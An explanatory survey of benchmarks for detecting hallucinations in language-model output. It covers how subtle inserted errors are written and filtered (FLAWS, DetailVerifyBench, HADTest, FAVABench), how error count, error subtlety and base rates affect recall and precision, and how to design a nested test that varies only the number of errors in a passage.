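A benchmark passage with one error in 20 claims resembles most of the faulty answers from a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong, but almost none of those from a model that gets 25% wrong.

Real errors can cluster, as they did in Codex's investment memos, which makes passages with a single error rarer than the table suggests. But at a fixed length, these passages should make up a larger share of faulty passages as models become more accurate. Longer outputs have the opposite effect, so a model that improves but also writes more may still produce passages with several errors.

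## Writing errors that are subtle and realistic

Two benchmarks that each put exactly one error in a passage can still differ greatly in difficulty. The Apollo passage contains the true sentence "They stayed on the Moon for more than 21 hours". The table gives four false versions of that sentence, from absurd to subtle. Each is meant for a copy of the passage with the correct launch date, 16 July.

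| False version | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| More than 21 years | Common sense |
| More than nine days | The passage itself, which has the crew back on Earth on 24 July |
| More than 31 hours | Knowing roughly how long this crew stayed |
| More than 22 hours | Knowing the exact figure, 21 hours and 36 minutes |

The first version is a length of time, as it should be, but is far outside the possible range. The second is within a plausible range but contradicts two nearby dates. Nothing in the passage contradicts the third, and it is true of the next mission, Apollo 12, so a careless search may seem to confirm it. Catching the fourth requires a fact that few people know precisely. A detector relying on the figure "about 22 hours" for the stay will probably accept it.

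Which of the last two errors is harder to catch depends on the detector. A detector with the right page open can easily see that 31 hours is wrong, but has to compare carefully to catch 22 hours. One that has opened a page about Apollo 12 instead may accept 31 hours and reject 22.

The fourth version is also nearly correct, since "about 22 hours" would be true. The subtler an error is, the more carefully designers have to check that the statement is false.

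Qiu and colleagues use a similar scale in HALUCHECK. Obvious errors include mismatched names and large numerical changes, while moderate errors use similar names or smaller changes. Subtle errors include slightly wrong attributes, wrong relations that the text only implies, and invented details that are hard to check.

People also find small errors harder to detect. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants rated content with minor hallucinations as more accurate than content with major ones, and were less confident in those ratings. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking told true from false better than others only when the hallucinations were major. *MedHallu* (2025) reports that the false medical answers that reliably fooled detection models were closer in meaning to the correct answer than other false answers were.

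### A detector that missed almost half

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) sorted invented quantities in financial summaries by the kind of check needed to find them. The summaries came from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and from versions that they had trained further. An automatic detector searched each summary for certain patterns and compared the matches with the source. Two annotators then labelled the output for a sample of 50 inputs, and the table covers only cases where they agreed.

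| Level | Example | Hallucinations in the sample | Detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 88 | 1 (1.1%) |
| Second level: a bare quantity | "3.3 billion" | 73 | 34 (46.6%) |
| Third level: an implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 35 | 16 (45.7%) |

Most of the jump from 1.1% to 46.6% comes from one gap in the rules, so it is weaker evidence that subtlety defeats detectors than it looks. Of the 34 second-level misses, 32 were in summaries of sources that contained no absolute figures. In the study's main results, the detector flagged no second-level hallucinations for such sources. If that was also true in the annotated sample, all 39 of its correct second-level detections were in the other summaries, where it missed only 2 of 41.

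Li and Liu also define each level by the method needed to detect it, so a pattern matcher was bound to do well on overt amounts. The study is better evidence that a detector can overlook a whole class of errors than that it will miss about half of all subtle ones.

The annotators found the subtler levels harder. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), fell from 0.88 for overt amounts to 0.66 and then 0.45. Leaving out the disputed cases probably removed some of the hardest ones.

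### Errors that match a common association

A false value can be hard to reject because it is usually right in similar cases. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a university and an employer, and trained small language models on texts about them. They linked surnames to attributes at an adjustable strength. At a strength of 0.9, the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time, and otherwise the attribute was random.

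The researchers then tested detectors that use signs of uncertainty in a model's probabilities, attention or internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but their performance fell sharply as the link strengthened.

The same pattern appeared with real facts. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two open models answered short factual questions, and the researchers measured how often the things named in each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. For the two open models, every detector got worse as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than guessing on the questions with the greatest overlap.

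One such error would be to give Apollo 11's launch date as 20 July, the day of the landing. These experiments tested whether a model's confidence reveals its own mistakes, so they don't show how well a detector would do if it could consult NASA's page. They are most relevant to detectors that rely on memory.

### Subtle errors in science

For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) collected 1,001 answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had a language model either reverse a statement or replace a term in each. One answer said that when cells replicate, there is a small chance that "your DNA" gets copied incorrectly, and the model changed this to "your RNA". RNA is the same type of molecule as DNA and is often discussed alongside it.

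Human annotators kept a change only if it was false but still coherent. In one batch of 400, 58% of the reversals and 57% of the replacements passed.

GPT-4o judged 67% of answers correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and located 47% of the replaced terms. Gemma 3 27B judged the most answers correctly, at 71%. When models looking for a replaced term chose the wrong words, about 61% of those words were unrelated to the error. Many were prominent technical terms or names elsewhere in the answer.

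All nine models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do considerably better, but there appear to be no published results for them.

### How FLAWS went from 13,179 errors to 713

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to write errors, filter them and insert them into scientific papers. They started with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. All had appeared online after January 2025, so models were less likely to have seen the originals in training.

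Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of every paper and wrote an error to undermine each claim. One error could involve changes in several places, so that the rest of the paper didn't reveal it. Each model then filtered the errors it had written.

| Errors remaining after each step | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Discard those the model calls invalid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
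| Discard those the model calls too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Discard those that don't match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Discard those the model can find | 1,560 | 632 |
| Discard those in files that fail to compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| Keep one per paper | 448 | 265 |

An error was invalid if the new text announced a mistake or only repeated a limitation the paper already had. To test which errors the model could find, a fresh copy of it was given the altered paper and told it contained an error.

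In the last step, people examined 59 errors from each model. They accepted 53 of Gemini's (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%). Most of the rejected ones restated an assumption or limitation instead of introducing a mistake. The models' own validity check had removed less than 1% of errors, so it was too lenient.

Filtering for difficulty can make this problem worse, because an "error" that isn't wrong is very hard to find. Suppose 1% of the generated errors are invalid, and the difficulty filter removes 90% of the valid errors but none of the invalid ones. The invalid share then rises from 1% to about 9%. People should therefore check the errors that survive the filters, as they did here, and not only a sample of the original ones.

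Five models then searched the finished papers. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could submit up to ten excerpts and 9% when only its first excerpt counted. The errors were unusually hard, since only about 5% of those GPT-5 wrote survived the filters. Models also got no credit for finding mistakes that were already in the original papers.

### Filtering against one model

The model that wrote each error in FLAWS failed to find it at least once. This could put that model at a disadvantage if other models tend to miss different errors.

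Suppose two detectors, A and B, each catch 60% of errors, and the benchmark's designer discards every error that A catches. If A always misses the same 40% and B's misses are unrelated to A's, A will score zero on the remaining errors and B will still score 60%, even though the two detectors are equally good overall.

Now suppose the same errors are hard for both detectors. On any attempt, each detector catches 90% of the easy half of the errors and 30% of the hard half. After A has filtered the errors once, both detectors score 37.5% on the rest, so the test is harder but still fair to both.

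The results for FLAWS look more like the second case.

| Model | Found of Gemini's errors | Found of GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-5's score is 30% lower on its own errors than on Gemini's. The same drop ranges from 26% to 38% for the three models that took no part in the filtering, so GPT-5 shows no particular disadvantage on its own errors. Gemini doesn't either, since it did better on its own errors than on GPT-5's. A disadvantage could still exist if models are also better at recognising the kinds of errors they write, which would offset it. Xi and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding each model's results on its own errors from their ranking.

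The errors GPT-5 wrote were harder for every model to detect, possibly because GPT-5 filtered them more strictly. It rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, whereas Gemini rejected 16%. Xi and colleagues leave open whether GPT-5 also writes subtler errors.

Designers can also filter out errors that are noticeable from the text alone. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into long image captions and asked GPT-5.2 to find them without seeing the image. They removed each error it found and told the model writing the errors why that error had failed.

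After two rounds of filtering with GPT-5.2, the share of wrong words that GPT-5.2 could find with the image fell from 75% to 53%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no part in the filtering, the share fell from 71% to 47%, so the removed errors were easy for both models.

### Are inserted errors easier than natural ones?

Benchmark designers insert errors partly because natural ones can be rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real reviews of conference papers and found hallucinations in the reviewers' comments only 20 times. With so few examples, a detector that caught 12 of the 20 could have a true recall between about 39% and 78%.

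Natural errors can also be hard to separate from one another. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on mathematical models that AI systems wrote for optimization problems. Each item in its set of inserted errors has one controlled error, but an item in its natural set can contain several interacting errors, some caused by an earlier one.

Inserted errors can stand in for natural ones only if detectors handle both the same way. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on several collections of answers based on supplied texts. GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request, while RAGTruth and the paper's new benchmark, TRIVIA+, contain natural errors. The detectors included Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge and a Mistral 7B model trained separately on each collection.

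| Detector and measure | HaluEval (inserted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Trained detector, AUROC | 99.9% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| Claude as judge, F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude as judge, AUROC | 81.5% | 82.5% | 76.6% |

Both detectors had much higher F1 scores on the inserted errors. But F1 rises with the share of faulty answers, which is half in HaluEval, about 18% in the RAGTruth test set and 35% in TRIVIA+. Claude's AUROC, which that share doesn't affect, was slightly higher on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, so the large difference in F1 doesn't mean that the natural errors were harder for Claude.

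The trained detector has an advantage on inserted errors by either measure, probably because it learned what GPT-3.5's deliberate mistakes look like. TRIVIA+ has much longer source texts, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the detector's F1 was still only 72.5% on TRIVIA+ answers with sources under 1,000 characters.

Inserting errors crudely makes such shortcuts especially easy to learn. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that when designers create errors by swapping answers between questions, a detector can recognise them just by measuring how much the answer differs in meaning from the source. Real hallucinations kept the topic and style of correct answers.

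*DetailVerifyBench* is a closer comparison because the natural and inserted errors are in captions of the same 1,000 images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which averaged more than 200 words, and annotators corrected its mistakes. The researchers then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. Models had to mark the wrong words.

| Model | F1, natural errors | F1, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
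| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 9% |

Inserted errors were far easier than natural ones for three of the four models, even after the filtering described above. Claude scored low on both sets. Differences in the number of errors could affect F1, and the inserted set has a different mix of error types, but the gap is just as clear within a single type. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the words in inserted colour errors and only 7% of those in natural ones.

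One likely reason is that someone inserting an error can change any fact, including one that is plain to see in the image, whereas natural errors tend to occur where the image is hard to interpret. A detector with similar visual ability may then make the same mistake. In text, natural errors may also be more common on topics where models have little information. This could partly explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better on inserted errors than on natural ones in Japanese newspaper articles, although people made those natural errors.

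Inserted errors may still be a good guide to how general models rank, as in HALUCHECK's factual texts. In *DetailVerifyBench*, the rank correlation between F1 on inserted and natural errors was 0.86, where 1 means the same order. Rankings that include a detector trained on inserted errors are less trustworthy. For example, the trained Mistral model beat Claude by 17 points of F1 on HaluEval but trailed it by 3 on TRIVIA+.

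A designer can also use a method between the two, eliciting errors by arranging the conditions under which a model answers. For example, a designer could ask about obscure subjects and keep the mistakes. The model would still make its own errors, but more often than in ordinary use. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish elicited errors from natural and synthetic ones.

### Reporting count and subtlety separately

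A test with one error in each passage can still be easy. The table gives the share of faulty passages in which a detector catches at least one error, assuming independent judgments and a per-claim detection rate of 90% for obvious errors and 30% for subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 90% | 30% |
| Three errors | 99.9% | 66% |

The detector does better on passages with one obvious error than on those with three subtle ones. Subtlety therefore has a larger effect than error count in this example, and a benchmark that publishes only the error count leaves it out. HALUCHECK publishes only a level of subtlety, so its readers can't tell how many errors each passage contains.

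Designers can report recall for each combination of count and subtlety, as in the table. Labels such as "subtle" mean different things in different benchmarks, so a measure such as the share of errors a named model finds without access to evidence is more useful. Readers also need to know which model wrote the errors, which model filtered them, and what share passed the filter.

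## Reading detector scores from benchmarks with different error counts

The same detector can score very differently on two benchmarks if one puts more errors in each faulty passage. The example detector from the earlier calculations catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. On passages of 20 claims, it flags 73% of those with one error, 95% of those with three and 33% of those with none. The table gives its scores on four benchmarks that differ only in their mix of faulty passages.

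| Faulty passages in the benchmark | Passage recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All have one error | 73% | 70% |
| Half have one, half have three | 84% | 75% |
| 20% have one, 80% have three | 91% | 79% |
| All have three errors | 95% | 81% |

These differences can make a better detector look worse. A detector that caught 80% of false claims, with the same false alarm rate, would have 86% recall on the one-error benchmark. That is below the weaker detector's 91% on the benchmark where most faulty passages have three errors.

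### Re-weighting a published score

If a paper reports recall separately for each error count, a reader can calculate the recall for a different mix:

recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

Here R₁ is the recall on passages with one error, and w₁ is the share of faulty passages in the reader's own use that have one error. The other terms are the same quantities for passages with two errors and with three or more. For the third row of the table, recall is 0.2 × 73% + 0.8 × 95% = 91%. The reader can then recalculate balanced accuracy from this recall and the unchanged false-alarm rate.

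Liu and colleagues report detection rates on RAGTruth by the number of marked spans in a response. Perplexity's pplx flagged 57% of responses with one marked span, 81% of those with two and 96% of those with three or more. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 91%, 99% and 99%.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides realistic weights by counting the unsupported claims in answers from eight legal question-answering systems. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about a national civil code. Of the 654 faulty answers, 61% had exactly one unsupported claim. The table applies the recall figures from RAGTruth to the answers of two systems that used the same search method.

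| Faulty answers | One error | Two | Three or more | Recall, pplx | Recall, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth test set | 63% | 22% | 16% | 68% | 94% |
| GPT-5, civil code | 79% | 7% | 14% | 64% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, civil code | 43% | 30% | 27% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5, GDPR | 50% | 37% | 13% | 71% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GDPR | 61% | 30% | 9% | 68% | 94% |

On the civil code, pplx's estimated recall is 11 points lower for GPT-5's answers than for Llama's, because more of GPT-5's faulty answers have only one error. GPT-6 Sol's estimated recall hardly changes, because it rarely misses even single errors. However, the civil-code figures for GPT-5 come from only 14 faulty answers, and an unsupported claim isn't quite the same unit as a marked span.

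The pattern reverses on the GDPR questions. GPT-5 still made fewer errors per claim than Llama, but its answers averaged 18 claims to Llama's 11, so it had more chances to make a second mistake. A more accurate model therefore doesn't always produce more single-error passages.

Readers can't re-weight a score for a different mix of passages unless the paper reports recall for each error count, because many combinations produce the same total. Suppose a paper reports only an overall recall of 91% and a mix of 20% one-error and 80% three-error passages. The detector might catch 73% of the one-error passages and 95% of the three-error passages, or 91% of both, or 55% and 100%. Recall on one-error passages could be anywhere from 55% to 91%, assuming it is no higher than recall on three-error passages.

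The possible range for recall on single errors is narrower when they make up more of the benchmark. From pplx's overall recall on RAGTruth and the 63% share of one-span responses, a reader could work out that its recall on those responses was between 50% and 69%. If a paper gives neither recall by error count nor the share of texts with each count, the reader can't calculate even a range. MEDEC avoids the problem for single errors because every faulty text has exactly one, but it provides no recall for texts with two or three.

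The average number of errors isn't enough either. The example detector flags 89% of passages with two errors each, but 84% of an equal mix of passages with one and three errors, although both sets average two errors per passage.

### Text from models that make fewer errors

Re-weighting also assumes that a detector's recall for a given error count is the same in the new text. This can be badly wrong when a different model wrote the text. In the study by Liu and colleagues, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% on RAGTruth responses by Llama 2 models but only 54% on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%.

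The GPT models' faulty responses contain fewer errors, averaging 1.3 marked spans compared with 2.0 for the Llama 2 models in Niu and colleagues' figures for the full dataset. But this explains only part of the difference. Even if every faulty GPT response had only one span, the usual one-span recall of 57% and false-alarm rate of 3.2% would give a balanced accuracy of 77%. With the same false-alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 54% means that pplx caught only about 11% of the faulty GPT responses. Something other than the number of errors must have made them harder for pplx to detect.

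GPT-6 Sol did not have this difficulty. Its balanced accuracy was 80% on the GPT responses and 78% on the Llama 2 responses. The two detectors tied at 82.7% over the whole dataset, so a developer who looked only at that score could easily choose pplx to check a GPT model's answers.

Image captions show a similar pattern. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) reports errors in 26.5% of sentences from the captioning model ShareGPT and 6.5% of those from Gemini 3, and finds that the more advanced models' errors are harder to detect. Even if all the errors were equally hard to detect, a detector's flags would be less reliable on captions with fewer errors. If it caught 60% of faulty sentences and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones, 68% of its flags would be right on ShareGPT's captions but only 29% on Gemini 3's.

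Scores from error-rich text can therefore overstate how well a detector will do on text from a more accurate model, because in error-rich text the faulty passages contain more errors, the errors are easier to spot, and more of the passages are faulty. The higher share of faulty passages doesn't affect recall, but it has a very large effect on precision.

### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose 5% of passages contain exactly one error and the rest contain none. Out of 1,000 passages, the example detector flags 36 of the 50 faulty ones and 316 of the 950 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are faulty, is only 10%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and correct passages, its precision would be 69%.

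The general formula, with π for the share of passages that are faulty, R for passage recall and F for the passage false-alarm rate, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Putting three errors in each faulty passage would raise precision only to 13%, because the detector would flag 48 of the 50 faulty passages but still flag 316 correct ones. Reducing false alarms has a larger effect. At the strict setting described earlier, which flags 5% of correct passages and 34% of one-error passages, precision is 26%, though the detector misses 33 of the 50 errors. For half of all flags to be right at a recall of 73%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 4%.

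For some uses, it is realistic to assume that 5% of passages contain an error and that each of those contains only one. In RAGTruth, 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers to questions contained an error. Those 48 answers had 51 marked spans in total, so at least 45 had exactly one.

With their one-span recall and overall false-alarm rates from RAGTruth, pplx would have a precision of 48% on such answers and GPT-6 Sol 14%. But pplx would miss 43% of the faulty answers, compared with only 9% for GPT-6 Sol. If pplx catches only 11% of the errors in GPT text, as its low balanced accuracy there suggests, its precision falls to about 15%, close to GPT-6 Sol's.

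Low error rates already matter for fabricated references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that an audit of 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS found 53 with fabricated citations, or about 1%. *HALLMARK* tested language models on bibliography entries, and 54% of the entries in the set used here were false. The last column shows what precision would be if 2% of references were false.

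| Model | False entries flagged | Correct entries flagged | Precision on the benchmark | Precision if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |

On the benchmark, GPT-5.1 has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77% compared with 63%. If only 2% of entries were false, GPT-5.1's F1 would fall to 8% and Gemini's to 24%. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised the share of false entries it flagged to 97% but also raised its false-alarm rate to 48%, so its precision at that 2% rate would still be about 4%.

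Naturally occurring fabricated references usually had several defects, such as a wrong title and a wrong author, while those made by altering a correct entry rarely did. A benchmark of altered entries could therefore underestimate how often a checker catches real fabrications. But even if GPT-5.1 caught every fabrication, its precision would rise only from 4% to 5%.

### One inserted error: HADTest

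HADTest and FAVABench look like a convenient pair for studying error count, since only FAVABench has faulty responses with several errors.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built HADTest from correct outputs for tasks such as question answering, summarization, paraphrasing and arithmetic. They had GPT-4o change only one span in each output. Two annotators then checked 1,240 altered outputs. About two-thirds passed, and the annotators repaired some of the rest. The final set has 1,124 faulty responses and 1,124 correct ones. The errors fall into 11 categories, which include ignoring an instruction and leaving out information as well as stating false facts.

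The researchers also trained detectors on about 90,000 examples made in a similar way. The largest, HAD-14B, correctly judged 89.1% of HADTest responses, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. HAD-14B did much worse on the errors that most resemble the false Apollo launch date.

| Type of error | Faulty responses | F1 | F1 with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall: one wrong fact | 66 | 35.9% | 37.8% |
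| Factual inference: several facts confused or misapplied | 54 | 26.9% | 52.2% |
| Fabricated entity: something that doesn't exist | 74 | 81.5% | 98.0% |

F1 here measures whether a model names the correct type of error, so a model that flags a response but chooses the wrong type gets no credit. HAD-14B confused the two types on which it scored lowest with each other, but Xu and colleagues found that it also often labelled these responses as free of hallucination. They attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

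Supplying Wikipedia passages almost doubled the F1 for inference errors but hardly improved it for single wrong facts. One possible reason is that the system searched with the whole question and answer, which may not retrieve a page about one detail.

All these responses have one error, so the number of errors can't explain why F1 varies so much. The high overall accuracy is also weak evidence that a detector can catch single wrong facts. Recall and inference errors make up only 120 of the 1,124 faulty responses, so a detector that missed all of them could still catch 89% of the faulty responses.

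HAD-14B can report only one wrong span per response. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs often have several, and suggest splitting longer outputs into smaller units before running the model on them.

### Natural errors: FAVABench

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) built FAVABench from answers by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models to 200 questions and requests for information. Twenty students marked the errors, with two assigned to each answer. Between 60% and 70% of the answers had at least one error, depending on the model.

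One answer, about Sebastian Barry's novel *A Long Long Way*, has three marked errors. The annotators corrected the publisher from Faber and Faber to Viking Press, corrected the publisher's nationality from British to American, and marked as false the claim that the book won the 2005 Dublin Literary Award. The two publisher errors are related, so a detector that accepts "Faber and Faber" will probably accept "British" too.

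### The same judges on both

Liu and colleagues ran six models on both benchmarks. The figures below are for statements that contradict known facts. For HADTest, the researchers used the 120 responses with recall or inference errors and all 1,124 correct responses.

| Model | Recall: FAVABench | Recall: HADTest | False alarms: FAVABench | False alarms: HADTest | Balanced accuracy: FAVABench | Balanced accuracy: HADTest |
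|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 72% | 48% | 12% | 67% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 73% | 63% | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| pplx | 72% | 59% | 42% | 6% | 65% | 77% |
| d1 | 41% | 53% | 24% | 8% | 58% | 73% |

Five of the six models had higher recall on FAVABench, as expected if more errors make a passage easier to flag. But all six had balanced accuracy 7 to 14 points lower there, because they raised many more false alarms. Error count can't directly explain those false alarms, since in both benchmarks they are flags on passages with no marked factual errors.

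The content of the correct responses may explain some of the difference. FAVABench answers consist mostly of facts about the world. HADTest also covers paraphrasing, story writing and arithmetic, so many of its correct responses probably contain few facts that a model could wrongly reject.

Labelling may also affect scores. The FAVABench annotators agreed on 75% of sentences, and if they missed an error, a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

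The higher recall on FAVABench may also come from a greater tendency to flag responses, whether or not they contain errors. We again assume that suspicion scores for faulty and correct responses follow bell curves of equal width. If pplx's cut-off on HADTest were lowered until it raised false alarms as often as on FAVABench, it would catch about 94% of the single errors, compared with 72% recall on FAVABench. Under that assumption, the passages with more errors were harder to tell apart from correct ones.

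The type of error also matters. Liu and colleagues separately tested models on HADTest responses with invented facts, such as one that lists a nonexistent "chromoflare device" among the important inventions of the twentieth century. Each response still had a single error, but all six models scored 12 to 18 points higher in balanced accuracy on these responses than on those with contradicted facts. On FAVABench, there was no consistent difference between the two types of error.

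Precision gives the opposite impression from balanced accuracy. GPT-6 Sol's precision is 72% on FAVABench and 39% on HADTest, even though its false-alarm rate was four times as high on FAVABench. Precision is higher on FAVABench because 59% of the FAVABench responses in this comparison were faulty, compared with 10% of those from HADTest.

### A score describes a detector and a benchmark together

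Belikova and Rykov make this argument for hallucination detection in general. They define a detector's score as its average result over a benchmark's items, under that benchmark's labels and metric. The definition includes converting the detector's output into the form the benchmark requires, for example by applying a cut-off or combining verdicts on separate claims. They write that the score "characterizes the detector-benchmark pair".

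Belikova and Rykov consider scores from different benchmarks directly comparable only if the items, labels, units, conversion steps and metrics are sufficiently similar. Error count is a property of the items, and the combining rule is part of the conversion step. Changing either can change the score without any change in how well the detector judges individual claims. Scores from HADTest and FAVABench are not directly comparable by this standard, because their items alone are too different.

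Their own experiments show how much the score can depend on the metric. They compared the spans one annotator marked with everything the other annotators had marked in the same texts. The average score was 7% when only identical spans counted as correct, 57% when the metric measured overlapping characters, and 75% when any span inside a marked region counted.

How designers obtain errors can have an even larger effect. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and found that flaws in the construction of widely used benchmarks explained much of the reported progress. A simple measure of text similarity achieved nearly perfect scores without access to a model's internal activity. Once the researchers controlled for the flaws, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were two methods that train a classifier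 on the model's internal activity.

Secondary descriptions of a benchmark can get such details wrong. FAVABench contains errors that models made unprompted, but Belikova and Rykov list it as synthetic, with errors inserted on purpose. Their description fits the training data for FAVA, the detector that Mishra and colleagues released with the benchmark. That data consists of Wikipedia-based passages with an average of 3.1 inserted errors. A reader who relied on the list would mistake results on natural errors for results on inserted ones.

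## Testing a detector at several error counts

A test of how error count affects detection should vary only the number of errors in a passage. In the published comparisons, passages with more errors also differed in length, the model that wrote them, or the kinds of error they contained. A tester can avoid this by making several versions of each passage with different numbers of errors.

### Eight versions of one passage

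The tester writes four false claims for the version of the Apollo passage with the correct launch date: a launch on 18 July, a stay of more than 31 hours, messages from 93 countries and a recovery ship named USS Yorktown. Each can replace its true counterpart independently of the others.

| Errors | Versions | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 4 | Date; stay; disk; ship |
| 2 | 2 | Date and stay; disk and ship |
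| 4 | 1 | All four |

The versions are nested, so every error that appears alone also appears in a pair and in the group of four. This keeps the average subtlety and position of the errors the same at every count. If the ship were always the lone error, the one-error score would mostly measure how hard the ship is to check. Position matters too, because models tend to miss errors in the middle of a document. A tester with less money can make one version per count and vary which error appears alone across passages.

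Zubeldia and colleagues came close to this design. They used a clean copy of each paper and altered copies that together covered every combination of error type and severity once, but they had no copies with just one error.

The clean version of a passage must contain no errors. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 look for inconsistencies in 50 scientific papers and judged 136 of its 196 suggestions to be real mistakes already in the papers. If one in ten supposedly clean passages contained an error, the example detector from the earlier calculations would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 37% instead of 33%. Testers should therefore run strong detectors on the originals, have people check every flag, and correct or discard the faulty passages.

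The four errors must not contradict one another, or a reader could detect them from the contradiction without checking any facts. The tester should also rate each error's subtlety before the test, because a low score could otherwise mean only that the errors were unusually subtle.

Each false claim should be about as long as the true one it replaces, because some detectors respond to length. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in medical physics worksheets. The faulty worksheets were often shorter because omitting a correction removed a whole step, so a model trained on them could learn to flag short worksheets.

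### Running and scoring the test

The detector should judge each version in a new session, because if it had already seen another version, it could find the error by comparing the two. Reviewing the same text twice in one session may also change the result. *Cross-Context Review* suggests that repeated review in one session may shift a model's attention between types of error, although the study did not track individual errors.

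The tester should choose the cut-off on a separate set of clean passages and use the same one at every error count. A cut-off chosen on faulty passages would be fitted to the number of errors in those passages, and one chosen on the test's own clean versions would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

The detector should also have to list the claims it flags as false, and it should get credit only if at least one of them is an inserted error.

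A detector can still find an error by luck. One random mark in a passage of 20 claims hits an error 5% of the time if there is one error and 20% of the time if there are four. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, some of the improvement in naming the wrong step came from flagging more solutions, though the models still improved after a correction for chance. With the nested design, the tester can check for luck directly by counting how often the detector marks the same claims in the clean version, where they are true.

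### Comparing the results with a prediction

A detector that catches 60% of errors that appear alone would catch at least one error in 84% of two-error passages and 97% of four-error passages if it judged each error independently. Actual results can be lower or higher simply because some errors are harder to catch than others.

The nested versions allow a second prediction that takes this into account. For each pair of errors, the tester looks at the two sessions in which one of them appeared alone and counts how often the detector missed both. If putting the errors together makes no difference, the detector should miss both about as often when they share a passage. The table gives recall on two-error passages for five imaginary detectors, all of which catch 60% of single errors on average.

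| How the detector behaves | Predicted from the average | Predicted from the same errors alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error with a 60% chance | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Catches 90% in half the passages and 30% in the rest | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| Catches one error in each pair 90% of the time and the other 30% | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| Runs one search per session, which finds all the evidence or none | 84% | 84% | 60% |
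| Becomes suspicious, so that two errors raise its detection rate to 75% | 84% | 84% | 94% |

When the two predictions differ, the cause is how hard errors are distributed across passages. Hard errors that occur in the same passages produce a shortfall, while a mix of easy and hard errors within each passage produces an excess. When observed recall differs from the prediction based on the same errors tested one at a time, the detector is treating the errors differently because they appear together. A shortfall from that prediction suggests that the errors were missed for a shared reason, such as one bad search, or that one error distracts the detector from another. An excess suggests that the errors make the detector more suspicious of the passage, or that one error helps reveal another.

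The two-error passages are better for finding an excess, since the 97% predicted for four-error passages leaves almost no room for one. The four-error passages can show whether a shortfall persists. In the example with one search per session, recall would still be 60% with four errors.

### How many passages

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of a score. For a recall of 73% measured on 400 separate one-error passages, the 95% interval is

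73% ± 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 400), or about ± 4.4 points

Halving this interval would take 1,600 passages.

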